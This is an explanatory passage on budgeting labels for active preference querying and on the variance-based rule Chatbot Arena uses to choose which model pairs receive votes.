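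A fair trial of active querying also needs a budget for reliable test data. In an experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. Training on one random label per pair worked as well as training only on unanimous pairs, so second opinions added little to the training data. They were essential for testing, however, because training raised accuracy by about four to six points on unanimous test pairs but by at most 2.4 points on test pairs with a single label. An operation that tested its reward models only on single labels could easily miss the benefit of a better selection rule.

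The economic case for active querying is strongest with expert annotators, because one expert comparison costs as much as about 3,300 judge calls. But most of the evidence comes from experiments with simulated labelers, where avoiding a label saves the least money.

### Adaptive sampling in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models, uses adaptive sampling with real voters. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one. The site fits a BTL model with one score per language model. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe a rule for choosing which two models answer. They pick each pair of models with a probability proportional to

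√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1)),

where n is the number of votes on that pair so far and v is the estimated variance of a vote. This is how much one more vote should narrow the confidence interval. If v is equal for two pairs, a pair with 100 votes gets the next vote about 31 times as often as a pair with 1,000. In their tests, adaptive sampling reached a given precision with fewer votes than random sampling, though the gain was smaller for the overall scores than for head-to-head win rates.

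Ranking language models avoids most of the difficulties of tuning one. Fifty models have only 49 unknown score differences. With a million votes, the lowest possible standard error on the worst pair is about 0.014, compared with 1.4 for a reward model with 2,048 features and 4,000 labels. The models stay the same while people vote, so old votes remain valid. The rule needs only a running count and a variance for each pair, so a day's delay hardly changes which pairs it selects, and it requires no extra responses.

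Voters also have an easier task when the site collects more votes on closely matched models than they would if it sought near-ties between responses. Two models of equal overall strength often give answers of very different quality to the same prompt. The site uses the votes directly to estimate the ranking, whereas a developer tuning a model has to use comparisons to teach it to write better answers to new prompts.
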